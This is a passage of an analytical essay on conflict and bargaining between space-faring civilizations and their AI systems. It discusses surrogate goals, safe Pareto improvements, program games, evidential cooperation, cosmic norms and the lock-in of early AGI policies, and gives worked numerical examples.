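If civilizations really are similar, the main way that an extra one adds to suffering is by creating extra borders.

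Two civilizations could each produce the same amount of value on average and still have incompatible goals. Riché's hypothesis is about how good their futures would be by our standards, not how well they would get along.

### Compassion as a target

Riché lists, without endorsing it, the argument that humanity's descendants might cause more suffering than other civilizations because conflicts may target their values. For example, if they cared about suffering, others could extort them by threatening to cause it.

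Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly expect strategic reasons for creating extreme suffering to arise especially where some agents are altruistic and others are indifferent. If two neighbouring civilizations were both indifferent, neither could influence the other by threatening to make strangers suffer, although both might cause a great deal of suffering as a by-product. If both were altruistic, each would be reluctant to carry out such a threat.

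This complicates Buhler's suggestion that suffering from conflict would be relatively unlikely if aliens cared about suffering more than our own AI did. Such aliens would be less willing to cause suffering but easier to extort, and our side would then be the one making the threat. In the formula, greater compassion on Earth lowers H but may raise C. With the crowded-universe inputs, suppose that compassion halves H to 0.5 but doubles the chance of conflict for Earth's descendants to 10%. Their total is then 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.45, only slightly below the original 1.48. Compassion would reduce suffering much more if it came with a reliable way of resisting threats.

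### Cosmic rescues

Humane descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions to help animals suffering in the wild on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a broader version, in which future agents discover that the universe is already full of things that matter morally, and then improve the condition of those things.

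Their rough estimate starts with a 20% chance that the universe is like this. If it is, future agents spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving existing harm. They also spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on malicious ones. As a share of all the resources spent on either, this gives

harm created: 1/40 = 2.5%

harm relieved: 0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5%.

By this estimate, someone who cares only about reducing harm would expect humanity's descendants to relieve about twice as much harm as they create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs wild guesses. They call the result an upper bound because future agents might run out of harm to relieve.

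DiGiovanni accepts most of the inputs but would set the ratio of altruistic to malicious spending at 10 to 1 at most. Many well-meaning agents may want to spread life, for example, which could create more extreme suffering. At 10 to 1, harm created rises to 10% and harm relieved falls to 4.5%, so the conclusion reverses. The break-even ratio is 21 to 1, and we have no evidence to show whether the future ratio will be higher or lower.

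The estimate also assumes that whatever future agents do for their own benefit is neutral, on average, for existing beings, and it doesn't count suffering among the new minds those agents create. Tomasik considers this omission the main problem. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If a civilization rescued the animals on one such planet and then used all the star's energy for computing, total suffering would fall only if the computers contained less than a two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the sunlit planet did.

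There may also be few animals to rescue. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and most of what exists may be like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists might also want to leave alien ecosystems alone. Tomasik adds that people could spread wild animals to far more planets than already have them. A civilization that avoided spreading suffering would probably prevent more of it than one that tried to rescue others while expanding carelessly.

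### Gains from trade

Humane descendants might try to stop other civilizations from causing suffering. If defence is strong, they couldn't do much by force, but they might trade for better treatment. Tomasik suggests persuading aliens to design their computing systems more humanely. He also expects any two civilizations to gain from trade if each values additional control less the more it already has.

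*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) uses the same idea to explain why advanced AI systems might cooperate. When additional resources bring little benefit, an agent loses little by giving them away or trading them. Returns also diminish in research, and in hard computing problems, where huge increases in resources bring only small improvements. If the value of territory grows with its logarithm, going from ten million galaxies to eleven million is worth the same as going from ten to eleven. A civilization that valued territory this way would give up a few galaxies for almost anything it wanted. One that valued every galaxy equally would bargain harder, though it could still trade for work that its neighbour could do with fewer resources.

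In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, a talk hosted by the Foresight Institute, Sandberg says alien civilizations would probably trade information or services, because shipping raw materials would cost more than the materials were worth. Deals could spread at the speed of light and reach well beyond either party's territory. But the two sides can't act at the same moment, so one has to do its part first and trust the other to follow, possibly for millions of years.

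Sandberg also lists conditions that would discourage war and so could allow trade, including flat borders between civilizations with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and the ability to destroy resources before an invader takes them. Mutually assured destruction, which many people credit with preventing nuclear war, would not work at large enough scales.

Humane treatment is well suited to trade of this kind because a civilization can provide it without shipping anything. Suppose redesigning its computers to avoid suffering would take 1% of an alien civilization's output, and Earth's descendants would give up as much as 3% of theirs to see it done. If the two economies are the same size, any transfer worth between 1% and 3% of output leaves both better off. In return for the redesign, Earth's descendants could share scientific results or run projects that the aliens value.

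The formula leaves out this benefit, which could be large because Earth's descendants might have several neighbours. In the crowded-universe example, expansion added 0.38 units of suffering. If ten neighbours each caused one unit in their own territory, persuading each to cause about 4% less would cancel the increase.

But paying neighbours to prevent suffering also gives them a reason to start causing it. The payment brings a real improvement if the aliens were already running the computers for their own purposes, but it is extortion if they built the computers in order to be paid for changing them. Trade is most likely to reduce suffering when the buyer can check what the seller would have done without a deal. Earth's descendants might struggle to check this from a great distance, with information that is millions of years old.

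### Conflict among Earth's own descendants

A civilization expanding from Earth could also divide into rivals without meeting any aliens. The philosopher Émile Torres has argued that this would happen and would lead to constant conflict. According to an essay reposted by Hot Air (2018), natural selection and deliberate modification of bodies and brains would turn settlers into different species, perhaps with unfamiliar emotions and mental abilities. They would also develop separate languages, religions, governments and technologies.

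*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Torres, accepts that suffering risks belong in any discussion of humanity's future in space but considers Torres's picture of a war of all against all largely flawed. It objects that Torres neglects the possibility that intelligence will no longer be biological and mixes different scenarios. It also warns that arguments against diversity in space come close to being arguments against diversity in general and could encourage totalitarianism. That warning has some force, because a government strong enough to prevent all divergence could also impose terrible values on everyone.

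Machine intelligence makes it less certain that settlers would diverge, since they could carry identical copies of the same AI system with the same goals. Descendants of one civilization could also agree on rules before they separate, which strangers cannot do. But they would know exactly what the others cared about, and so what to threaten. Many would also live within the same galaxy, where defence has much less of an advantage.

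Groups originating on Earth could also come into conflict with each other far sooner than with aliens. In the grabby aliens model, a first meeting with aliens is typically hundreds of millions of years away or more. Settlers around neighbouring stars could become rivals within centuries of arriving, and rival AI systems could threaten each other before anyone left the Solar System.

Counting borders gives a rough comparison between the risk of conflict with aliens and the risk of conflict among Earth's descendants. Suppose Earth's descendants hold a million galaxies, arranged in a cube with 100 on each side, and every galaxy becomes independent. The cube has about 3 million internal borders between neighbouring galaxies and only 60,000 on its outer surface, where aliens might be. An alien border would have to be about 50 times as dangerous as an internal one for the two risks to be equal.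 If there is only a one-in-ten chance that aliens are there, it would have to be about 500 times as dangerous.

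## Bargaining policies that could be adopted before any contact

Before contact, a civilization can decide how it will respond to threats and which compromises it will accept. Some of these policies have no effect unless the other side has independently adopted a compatible one. Policies that a civilization can adopt alone are much easier to put in place, but their effect usually still depends on what the other side knows and believes.

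### Refusing to give in

A policy of never giving in leaves threateners with nothing to gain, but it deters only those that believe in it and learn of it before binding themselves. Suppose a threatener puts probability c on the refusal being genuine, and thinks that a victim who was bluffing would give in 90% of the time. It then expects its threat to succeed with probability

q = (1 − c) × 0.9.

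In the earlier example, where the threatener would gain ten times as much from a concession as it would lose by carrying out the threat, it no longer benefited from making threats once q fell below about 9%. The victim therefore has to make the threatener about 90% sure that the victim will refuse. If the threatener is only 80% sure, q is 18% and it makes the threat. A victim that was bluffing can then still give in, but one that has bound itself to refuse will suffer the threatened harm.

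Nothing can deter a threatener that has already bound itself. In the earlier example, a neighbour set out 500 million years ago from a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light. If Earth announced a policy of refusal today, the message would reach the neighbour's leading ships in 500 million years, well before the two frontiers met. But if those ships carry fixed rules about threats, the rules would already be a billion years old when the message arrived. The policy could then deter the neighbour only if the neighbour had predicted it before launch.

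Refusal is therefore a gamble on how many threateners will ignore it. Suppose that every neighbour would threaten a civilization known to give in, and that each concession would cost it 1% of its resources. If it refuses, a share t of its neighbours threaten it anyway and carry out their threats, and the victim considers each of these as bad as losing 20% of its resources. Refusing is better if

t × 20% < 1%,

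so it is worthwhile only if fewer than one neighbour in twenty ignores the policy. The more a civilization cares about the suffering that others can threaten to cause, the smaller t has to be.

People sometimes gain by being willing to refuse a bad offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost any offer and so receive almost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, note that people in experiments often end up with an equal split, and suggest that anger at unfair treatment works as a credible commitment. The proposers in these experiments are also human and can predict that anger, but an alien civilization might not be able to.

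Refusing to give in to threats also makes threateners worse off. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that they might punish civilizations for adopting a policy of refusal, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would target whatever the civilization valued when it was deciding whether to adopt the policy. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable.

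### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged but makes the threat harmless. In Baumann's example, Alice cares about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob knows this, he can threaten to make the sphere. Ideally, Alice is exactly as likely to pay as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

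People can't easily adopt a surrogate goal themselves, but they could build AI systems that have one from the start. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year.

The harm from threats is the number of threats multiplied by the share aimed at things the victim really values, the share of those that threateners carry out, and the harm from each threat carried out. The table uses invented figures for a civilization that gives in to 70% of threats.

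| | No surrogate | Well-matched surrogate | Surrogate that attracts threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats made | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Threats aimed at real values | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Share that threateners carry out | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Harm from each of these | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total harm** | 300 | 30 | 300 |
| Concessions made | 70 | 70 | 175 |

The well-matched surrogate removes 90% of the harm, but the civilization makes just as many concessions. In the last column, the surrogate has made threats easier or more profitable, so there are 250 of them, and 40% still target real values. The surrogate therefore no longer reduces harm, and the civilization makes two and a half times as many concessions. In general, a surrogate reduces harm only if fewer threats target real values. For comparison, a refusal policy that deterred 95 of the original 100 threats would leave 5 × 10 = 50 units of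 harm and no concessions.

Some threats might still target real values because the threatener hasn't heard of the surrogate or doesn't believe in it. Others might target both at once to put more pressure on the victim. Baumann suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as one that gets worse as the sphere gets bigger, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere. If the victim cares exactly as much about the surrogate as about the original goal, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes making the victim care slightly more about the surrogate.

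A surrogate goal that is too attractive to threaten would bring more threats, so a threat against it has to take about as many resources to carry out as the original threat. Threats to make platinum spheres would become easier to carry out if mining technology improved. A civilization that others might extort by simulating minds in pain might do better to adopt the goal of preventing equally large computers from doing pointless arithmetic. Both threats would take about the same amount of energy and equipment, even if the prices of these changed.

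Even a well-chosen surrogate goal can't ensure that every threatener would lose as much by carrying out the surrogate threat as by carrying out the original. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models threateners that know better than the victim what they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to their reputation. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this kind of private information as a key obstacle. Suppose half of all threateners would lose 20% less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the original, and the other half would lose 20% more. The second half will keep threatening real values. The victim could get them to switch by giving in more readily to surrogate threats, but that would also encourage the first half to make more of them.

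A surrogate goal must not distort the civilization's other behavior. Alice could choose something so rare that it never comes up by accident, or care about a platinum sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat. Her new goals also need to be stable. Once she cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann thinks a commitment not to change her goals again could solve this, though it might also block changes she might want to make for other reasons.

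AI agents can already behave roughly as the proposal requires. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens an agent built on a language model, and paired each threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. They measured whether the agent gave in to both kinds of threat equally often. Simply instructing the agent to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it on examples or using a three-step procedure. In that procedure, the model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such message as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then decides how to respond. Each step uses a separate prompt, and the last one doesn't mention surrogate goals, because telling the model that the threat is harmless might make it less likely to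 give in.

The three-step procedure also had few side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody had made a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1 to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for trained models. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They are evidence that a target can respond in the intended way, but no agent in them chose which threat to make, so they don't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

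One side can adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener's agreement, but the threatener has to know about the goal and believe that it is real.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalized surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds no matter how the players would otherwise have bargained, so they can accept it without predicting how that bargaining would have gone.

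In their model, players hand their decisions to representatives, which could be human negotiators or AI systems. Call the original game Γ. It consists of the possible combinations of actions and a function u that gives each player's payoff from each combination. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach when they play it. The players can instead tell them to play a modified game Γˢ, which allows only some of the original actions and may give the representatives different payoffs to pursue. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

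u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

The same function u appears on both sides, so the players judge the result by their original preferences, not by the payoffs they gave their representatives.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) work through an example in which two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or let the other have it, and can do either with or without an army. If only one side has an army, it invades and gains 5 while the other loses 5, so by default both sides arm. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries leave their armies at home but tell their representatives to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The table gives the first country's payoff and then the second's.

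| | With armies | Without armies | What the unarmed representatives pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers in the last column as they would have faced with armies, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the balanced strategy for this game, they clash one time in sixteen, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The change can't hurt either country however often the representatives make demands, so the countries don't need to know that frequency.

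This argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The first assumption is hard to dispute for capable players. The second could fail if a representative knew that the war wasn't real and cared about that. The agreement Clifton describes, in which two sides accept the result of a simulated war, depends on a similar assumption.

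Neither country can adopt this policy alone, because an unarmed country facing an armed one would lose 5, so each must make its instructions conditional on the other doing the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe improvements that need only one side to change. In their example, two robots share a resource, and one has an incentive to steal from the supply, so the other wastes effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the other robot can stop guarding. The owner also adjusts the first robot's goals so that it bargains over other matters exactly as before, which gives the other side no reason to retaliate. A surrogate goal is meant to work in a similar way.

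Making conflict less harmful could tempt each side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an agent that demands 60% of a prize but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its counterpart would not take part in a safe Pareto improvement. If the counterpart does not take part, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. A counterpart that expected this would have reason to refuse the arrangement. One remedy is to have the original demands set by someone who would still suffer if bargaining failed.

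### What agents can prove if they can read each other's programs

Civilizations might agree to replace war with something harmless but insist on different replacements. Oesterheld and Conitzer identified this problem of choosing between safe Pareto improvements, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly solves it. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing an action. Players can therefore make conditional commitments such as "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise don't".

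Readable programs don't guarantee agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both sides get 0. Each side might expect the other to give way, and so submit a program that always chooses its own favourite slot.

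Their solution is to add a renegotiation step to each program:

1. If the other program cannot renegotiate, play as originally planned.
2. If it can, work out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the original plan.

In the scheduling example, both programs might propose the third slot whenever they would otherwise fail to meet. This step changes the outcome only when both sides prefer the new one. The paper proves that adding the step is a safe Pareto improvement when both sides propose the same improvements. It also proves that each player expects to do at least as well with some program that can renegotiate, assuming players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

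A further result covers cases where the two sides disagree over which improvement to choose. Each program now specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the two sides choose from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if no change could benefit one side without hurting the other. A player can safely include outcomes that give its opponent no more than the opponent's worst efficient outcome would, or no more than the opponent would have got anyway, because including them gives the opponent no reason to bargain harder. If both players include these outcomes, each is guaranteed at least its own lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, both get at least 1 and avoid the 0.

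Under the guarantee, neither of two civilizations disputing a group of galaxies does worse than if it had peacefully given up its whole claim. They could satisfy it by leaving the galaxies empty, which would disappoint two civilizations that wanted territory but would prevent the suffering caused by war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their argument cannot establish a stronger guarantee in general, because players can hold beliefs that leave them at the minimum.

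These results rest on strong assumptions. Players must know everyone's payoffs, be able to read each other's programs exactly, and submit their programs at the same time. When a player expects to do equally well with two programs, it must choose the one that is more open to renegotiation. It must also be certain that its opponent won't respond to its extra offers by becoming more demanding.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since questioned the last assumption. An opponent might look only at whether a program accepts safe Pareto improvements, and bargain more aggressively with any program that does. The published method also offers its fallback outcome to anyone with a suitable program, however hard that program bargains, so an opponent has little to lose by being aggressive. The Center thinks that making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but has not confirmed it formally.

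A civilization can build a renegotiating system without the cooperation of others. Under these assumptions, it loses nothing by doing so, but it gains only if it meets another civilization that has also built one.

### Which assumptions survive between strangers

Mutual transparency is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy across millions of light years. A civilization could transmit one program and run another, so a received copy is weak evidence of what the sender runs. The copy would also be millions of years old when it arrived, and the sender might have replaced the program since.

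Transparency is more realistic at a border, where the two sides could leave disputes to guardians that both had inspected. This would not help with threats that a civilization could carry out deep inside its own territory, where the other side has no inspectors.

Some promises need much less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that other players can check by watching what happens. One such promise is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. A neighbour could check by telescope that no fleet was approaching, but a promise not to simulate suffering is much harder to check from outside.

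DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose their programs without first seeing each other's. Distance also makes this assumption more realistic, because two civilizations that fix their policies before launch would choose this way. But they would not know each other's payoffs, so they might not recognize an improvement. For example, two civilizations that dislike losses would both prefer an empty galaxy to a war, but a civilization that wants its neighbour destroyed would not.

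Alien civilizations might also disagree with us about what counts as a threat. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade, and a surrogate goal that becomes active only in response to threats depends on that distinction. Safe Pareto improvements require less agreement, because the two sides don't have to decide who is threatening whom, or what division would be fair, as long as they accept the same harmless substitute for conflict.

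Surrogate goals have a separate weakness when several civilizations care about the same thing. Suppose ten civilizations care about suffering anywhere in the universe, and each would give up 1% of its resources to prevent a particular atrocity. A neighbour that threatened the atrocity might extract concessions from all ten. If each has a different surrogate goal, a surrogate threat affects only one of them, so the neighbour could gain up to ten times as much by threatening real suffering. To avoid this, all ten would need the same surrogate, or surrogates that overlap as much as their real values do. Baumann considers this a difficult coordination problem because the choice of surrogate is arbitrary. Wasted energy might be a natural choice, since every advanced civilization would understand it, but nobody has shown that civilizations would settle on it without contact.

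Self-modification is easier to make credible if it happens early. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she would rather nobody knew, so Baumann recommends announcing the change before making it. A civilization could also build the surrogate goal into every probe it launches. A neighbour could then compare probes from many places, and faking the goal in all of them would be difficult. The neighbour would still have to trust that the probes' goals matched those of the decision-makers further inside the territory.

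Surrogate goals look more promising between strangers than program games, because they require only one side to make itself understood, while a program game requires each side to read and trust the other's program. The advantage is smaller for civilizations that care about suffering, since a surrogate goal works well for them only if others with the same concern choose a matching one.

### Acting on what others probably decide

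Civilizations that will never exchange a message might still coordinate if they reason alike. Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea in 2017 as "multiverse-wide cooperation via correlated decision making", now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that reason about such questions much as we do. Our decision to cooperate is then evidence that they cooperate too, even though it can't cause them to.

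The prisoner's dilemma shows how similar they would have to be. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. If r is the chance that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make, the expected payoffs are

cooperating: 3r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + 2r

defecting: 2r + 4 × (1 − r) = 4 − 2r.

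Cooperating is better if r is above 75%. Defenders of causal decision theory, in which only an action's effects matter, reject this calculation. They argue that the other player has either cooperated or not, and that defecting is better either way. Whether this kind of cooperation makes sense therefore depends on an unresolved dispute about rational choice.

With several neighbours, a much weaker correlation could be enough. Suppose a civilization could gain 1% of its resources by making threats, and each of ten neighbours would cost it 2% by threatening it. Renouncing threats is worthwhile if the decision raises the probability that each neighbour has also renounced them by more than δ, where

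10 × δ × 2% = 1%,

so δ is 5 percentage points. Civilizations might use the same reasoning to settle on a common surrogate goal or on a willingness to renegotiate.

The correlation between civilizations' decisions may be weakest with the civilizations that matter most. If a compassionate civilization renounces threats to cause suffering, its decision is evidence about what other compassionate civilizations will do, but they were unlikely to make such threats anyway. It is much weaker evidence about an indifferent civilization, which faces a different choice and may reason differently. A civilization can adopt this kind of policy alone, but if it has overestimated the correlation, it gives up an advantage and gets nothing in return.

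### Cosmic norms

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that advanced civilizations may already share norms that newcomers have reason to follow. He calls whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale the "cosmic host", which could include galactic civilizations, superintelligent AI systems, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Their norms might arise because advanced societies converge on similar values, because neighbours develop rules by dealing with each other, or because distant civilizations predict each other's choices and act accordingly.

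Bostrom argues that we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might treat us according to how well we follow them, and a newcomer may owe some deference to those who were there first. He therefore recommends building superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen": cooperative, modest in its demands and willing to follow rules it did not choose. It would not insist on its own view of how much influence each party deserves. The norms might, for example, give each civilization one vote or weight votes by available energy.

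If such norms exist, they could give civilizations a common standard of fairness, which the other policies do not provide. Modest goals would make conflict less likely even without such norms. Bostrom observes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A civilization with preferences like these has little to gain from a risky fight over territory.

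This guidance is useful only if five conditions hold. Advanced civilizations must be rational in roughly the way game theory assumes, be able to coordinate over enormous distances, and have stable preferences about what happens outside their own territory. Those preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and we or our AI systems must be able to work out what they are. Even if each condition were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be only about a third.

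Each condition is open to doubt. Evolution on Earth has produced many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and octopuses solve problems well without anything like human institutions. Some advanced civilizations might hide or have no interest in others. A rule that exists only because a strong civilization can impose it on weak ones also looks more like domination than a shared norm. It might still be wise to obey such a rule, but the moral argument for obeying would be much weaker.

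Bostrom's reasons for thinking that a host probably exists also limit its relevance to conflict between neighbours. His main reasons are that we may live in a simulation, that the universe may be infinite or immensely large, and that there may be many universes. He thinks the observable universe may well contain no other civilizations. Most members of the host could therefore be permanently out of reach, and we could infer little from their existence about whether a particular neighbour followed any norms.

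A civilization can decide on its own to be modest and cooperative, but it becomes easy to exploit if it also gives in to anyone who claims to speak for a cosmic norm. It could avoid much of this risk by deferring to a norm only when it has independent evidence that others follow it.

### Quiet civilizations as mediators

Civilizations that never expand ("quiet") could help those that do ("grabby"). In a note added to an essay in *Our Future*, Hanson suggests that two grabby civilizations may both have received messages from dozens of the same quiet civilizations before they meet. Those messages could give them shared expectations and reference points, such as where a border should run or which surrogate goal to use. Hanson adds that quiet civilizations might distribute entangled quantum particles, which could give both sides matching random results and let them draw lots at a distance.

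A mediator can help even if it has no power to enforce anything. Suppose A and B insist on different standards of fairness, but each would rather adopt the other's standard than fight. If the mediator recommends one standard to both, and each knows the other has received the recommendation, both have a reason to expect the same choice. A proposal from A or B would be less persuasive because it would probably favour whoever made it.

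Mediators can also be closer to both sides than the two sides are to each other. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light years apart, a message sent today from the midpoint would reach the neighbour's leading ships after about 167 million years. If Earth's descendants also set out today at half the speed of light, the message would reach their ships after about 333 million years. Both sides would receive it at least 400 million years before their frontiers met.

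The two sides would need a reason to believe the message. They could at least be sure when a signal was sent if it arrived directly at the speed of light, whereas an archive buried on a dead planet could have been altered. An expanding civilization could still set up a fake mediator to recommend terms that suited it. Hanson therefore suggests that quiet civilizations back up their messages by giving up something valuable, but doesn't say what a small civilization could do to convince two much larger ones.

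Dozens of mediators might also make different recommendations, and the two sides would then have to agree on which to follow. Bostrom hopes that good cosmic citizens would help end conflicts between others, but he warns that clumsy interference can do harm or draw the mediator into the fight. Simple recommendations would reduce both problems, since independent mediators are more likely to agree on "stop where you first touch" than on a detailed treaty.

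A quiet civilization can start mediating alone, but its messages help only if both expanding civilizations notice and use them. Hanson suggests sending signals to follow the light from a cosmic explosion, when distant astronomers are likely to be looking in the right direction. If Earth's descendants decided not to settle space, they could still try to influence meetings between civilizations that did.

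## What research before launch could change

Tristan Cook thinks the question of how to treat alien civilizations matters now because of how people may build artificial general intelligence, but he raises two doubts about the practical use of the estimates discussed earlier. Earth's descendants probably won't see another expanding civilization for hundreds of millions of years, if they ever do. By then they should be technologically mature and may not need advice from the twenty-first century. Perhaps, too, nothing people do today has effects that last so long.

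### Lock-in

Cook expects humanity to hand control of the future to an AGI, on purpose or by accident. Some of the AGI's features might never change after that, including its values, commitments and decision theory (the rule by which it chooses between actions). The people who design it would then be choosing a policy for first contact, even if they never thought about aliens. On this argument, the deadline for research is the handover, which could be only years away.

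An AI can keep a flawed rule even when it is free to change it. For example, an AI that counts only what its actions cause sees no value in the evidential cooperation described earlier. When it reviews that judgement, it applies the same standard and finds no mistake. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni treats attitudes to decision theory as something AIs won't correct on their own, and asks how much the choices of later AI systems will depend on what earlier ones, or their makers, happened to believe.

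Lock-in has to be extremely reliable to matter here, though. In the earlier example of two civilizations a billion light years apart, the frontiers meet after 750 million years. If something has a 1% chance of replacing the policy in each million years, the policy survives until the meeting with probability

0.99⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000. For an even chance of surviving, the risk has to be below about one in 1,000 per million years. Nothing people have built offers a precedent, although digital systems that check their own copies might manage it. An early choice could also matter without surviving intact, if it influenced whatever replaced it.

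### Separation

Distance is a reason for early work even if nobody locks in any values on Earth. It is tempting to say that probes are beyond help once they leave, but that is too strong. Radio messages travel faster than ships, so home can send corrections after launch. If a frontier advances at a fraction f of the speed of light and meets a neighbour t years after launch, the last correction that arrives in time leaves home after

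(1 − f) × t.

If expansion proceeds at half the speed of light and the meeting comes after 750 million years, the home civilization has 375 million years to improve the policy. At 90% of light speed, with the same meeting date, it has 75 million years.

Earth cannot advise its ships in time on the particular civilization they meet. In the same example, the first light from the neighbour's expansion passes Earth's leading ships after about 333 million years and reaches Earth after 500 million. Advice sent at once would arrive at the border 125 million years after the meeting. Earth can supply better general principles, but the ships have to judge the neighbour themselves.

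Nor can the ships learn from one another at first. Suppose two civilizations set out at the same time from a distance D apart, and both expand at speed s. After t years their territories touch along a circle of radius

√((s × t)² − (D/2)²).

If two civilizations start a billion light years apart and each expands at half the speed of light, they first touch after a billion years. The circle where their frontiers meet then widens faster than light for 155 million years, reaching a radius of about 290 million light years. Every outpost it passes in that time makes its own first contact before hearing about any earlier one. If all the outposts carry the same policy, they all repeat any mistake in it.

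Dispersal also gives more parties the chance to do something terrible. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, considers disasters that could destroy a civilization spanning a galaxy, such as self-replicating weapons or vacuum decay, and stresses that one settlement is enough to start one. If each of N settlements has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

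1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If an event has an independent one-in-a-million chance of happening at each of a million settlements, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%. Long communication delays make distant settlements hard to govern, so JordanStone thinks effective rules may have to exist before the first interstellar mission leaves.

The argument applies only partly to bargaining. A space settlement that triggers vacuum decay destroys everything within reach, while one that starts threatening its neighbours causes one conflict, which may not spread. Separation can also protect people. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could permanently escape each other's disasters. Speed alone would not be enough, because a disaster spreading at the speed of light would catch up with them. The expansion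 of space would eventually put them out of its reach, but nobody could then correct the probes either.

### What a wiser successor could not repair

A mature civilization would have much better minds for this research and an enormous amount of time to do it. A reader of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* raised this objection and also cited eleven "metalaws" of first contact, which an Austrian space lawyer devised in 1970, as a reminder of how much current thinking about aliens is guesswork. Today's proposals could look just as quaint in fifty years.

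Waiting for better minds would also put very few galaxies out of reach. By Ord's figures, about three of the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe become unreachable each year. Delaying launch by 10,000 years would therefore lose about 30,000 galaxies, or 0.00015% of the total. Anyone who could choose between launching soon with a policy written today and launching much later with a better one should wait.

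Delaying launch for research is difficult because everyone capable of launching has to wait. *What can we say about the cosmic host* cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that even if a dominant civilization agrees not to expand, splinter groups can send their own missions once the costs fall far enough. A single self-replicating probe could start an expansion that later, wiser expansions would have to catch up with.

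The argument that more competent AI systems can do this work later is convincing for most of it, including drafting terms for a border or estimating what a particular neighbour wants. It is much less convincing for mistakes that can't be corrected later. DiGiovanni considers it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that advanced AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements without special effort from researchers. The doubt arises because an early AI, or the people overseeing it, might first make a crude commitment that rules these improvements out, or behave in a way that gives others no reason to take part.

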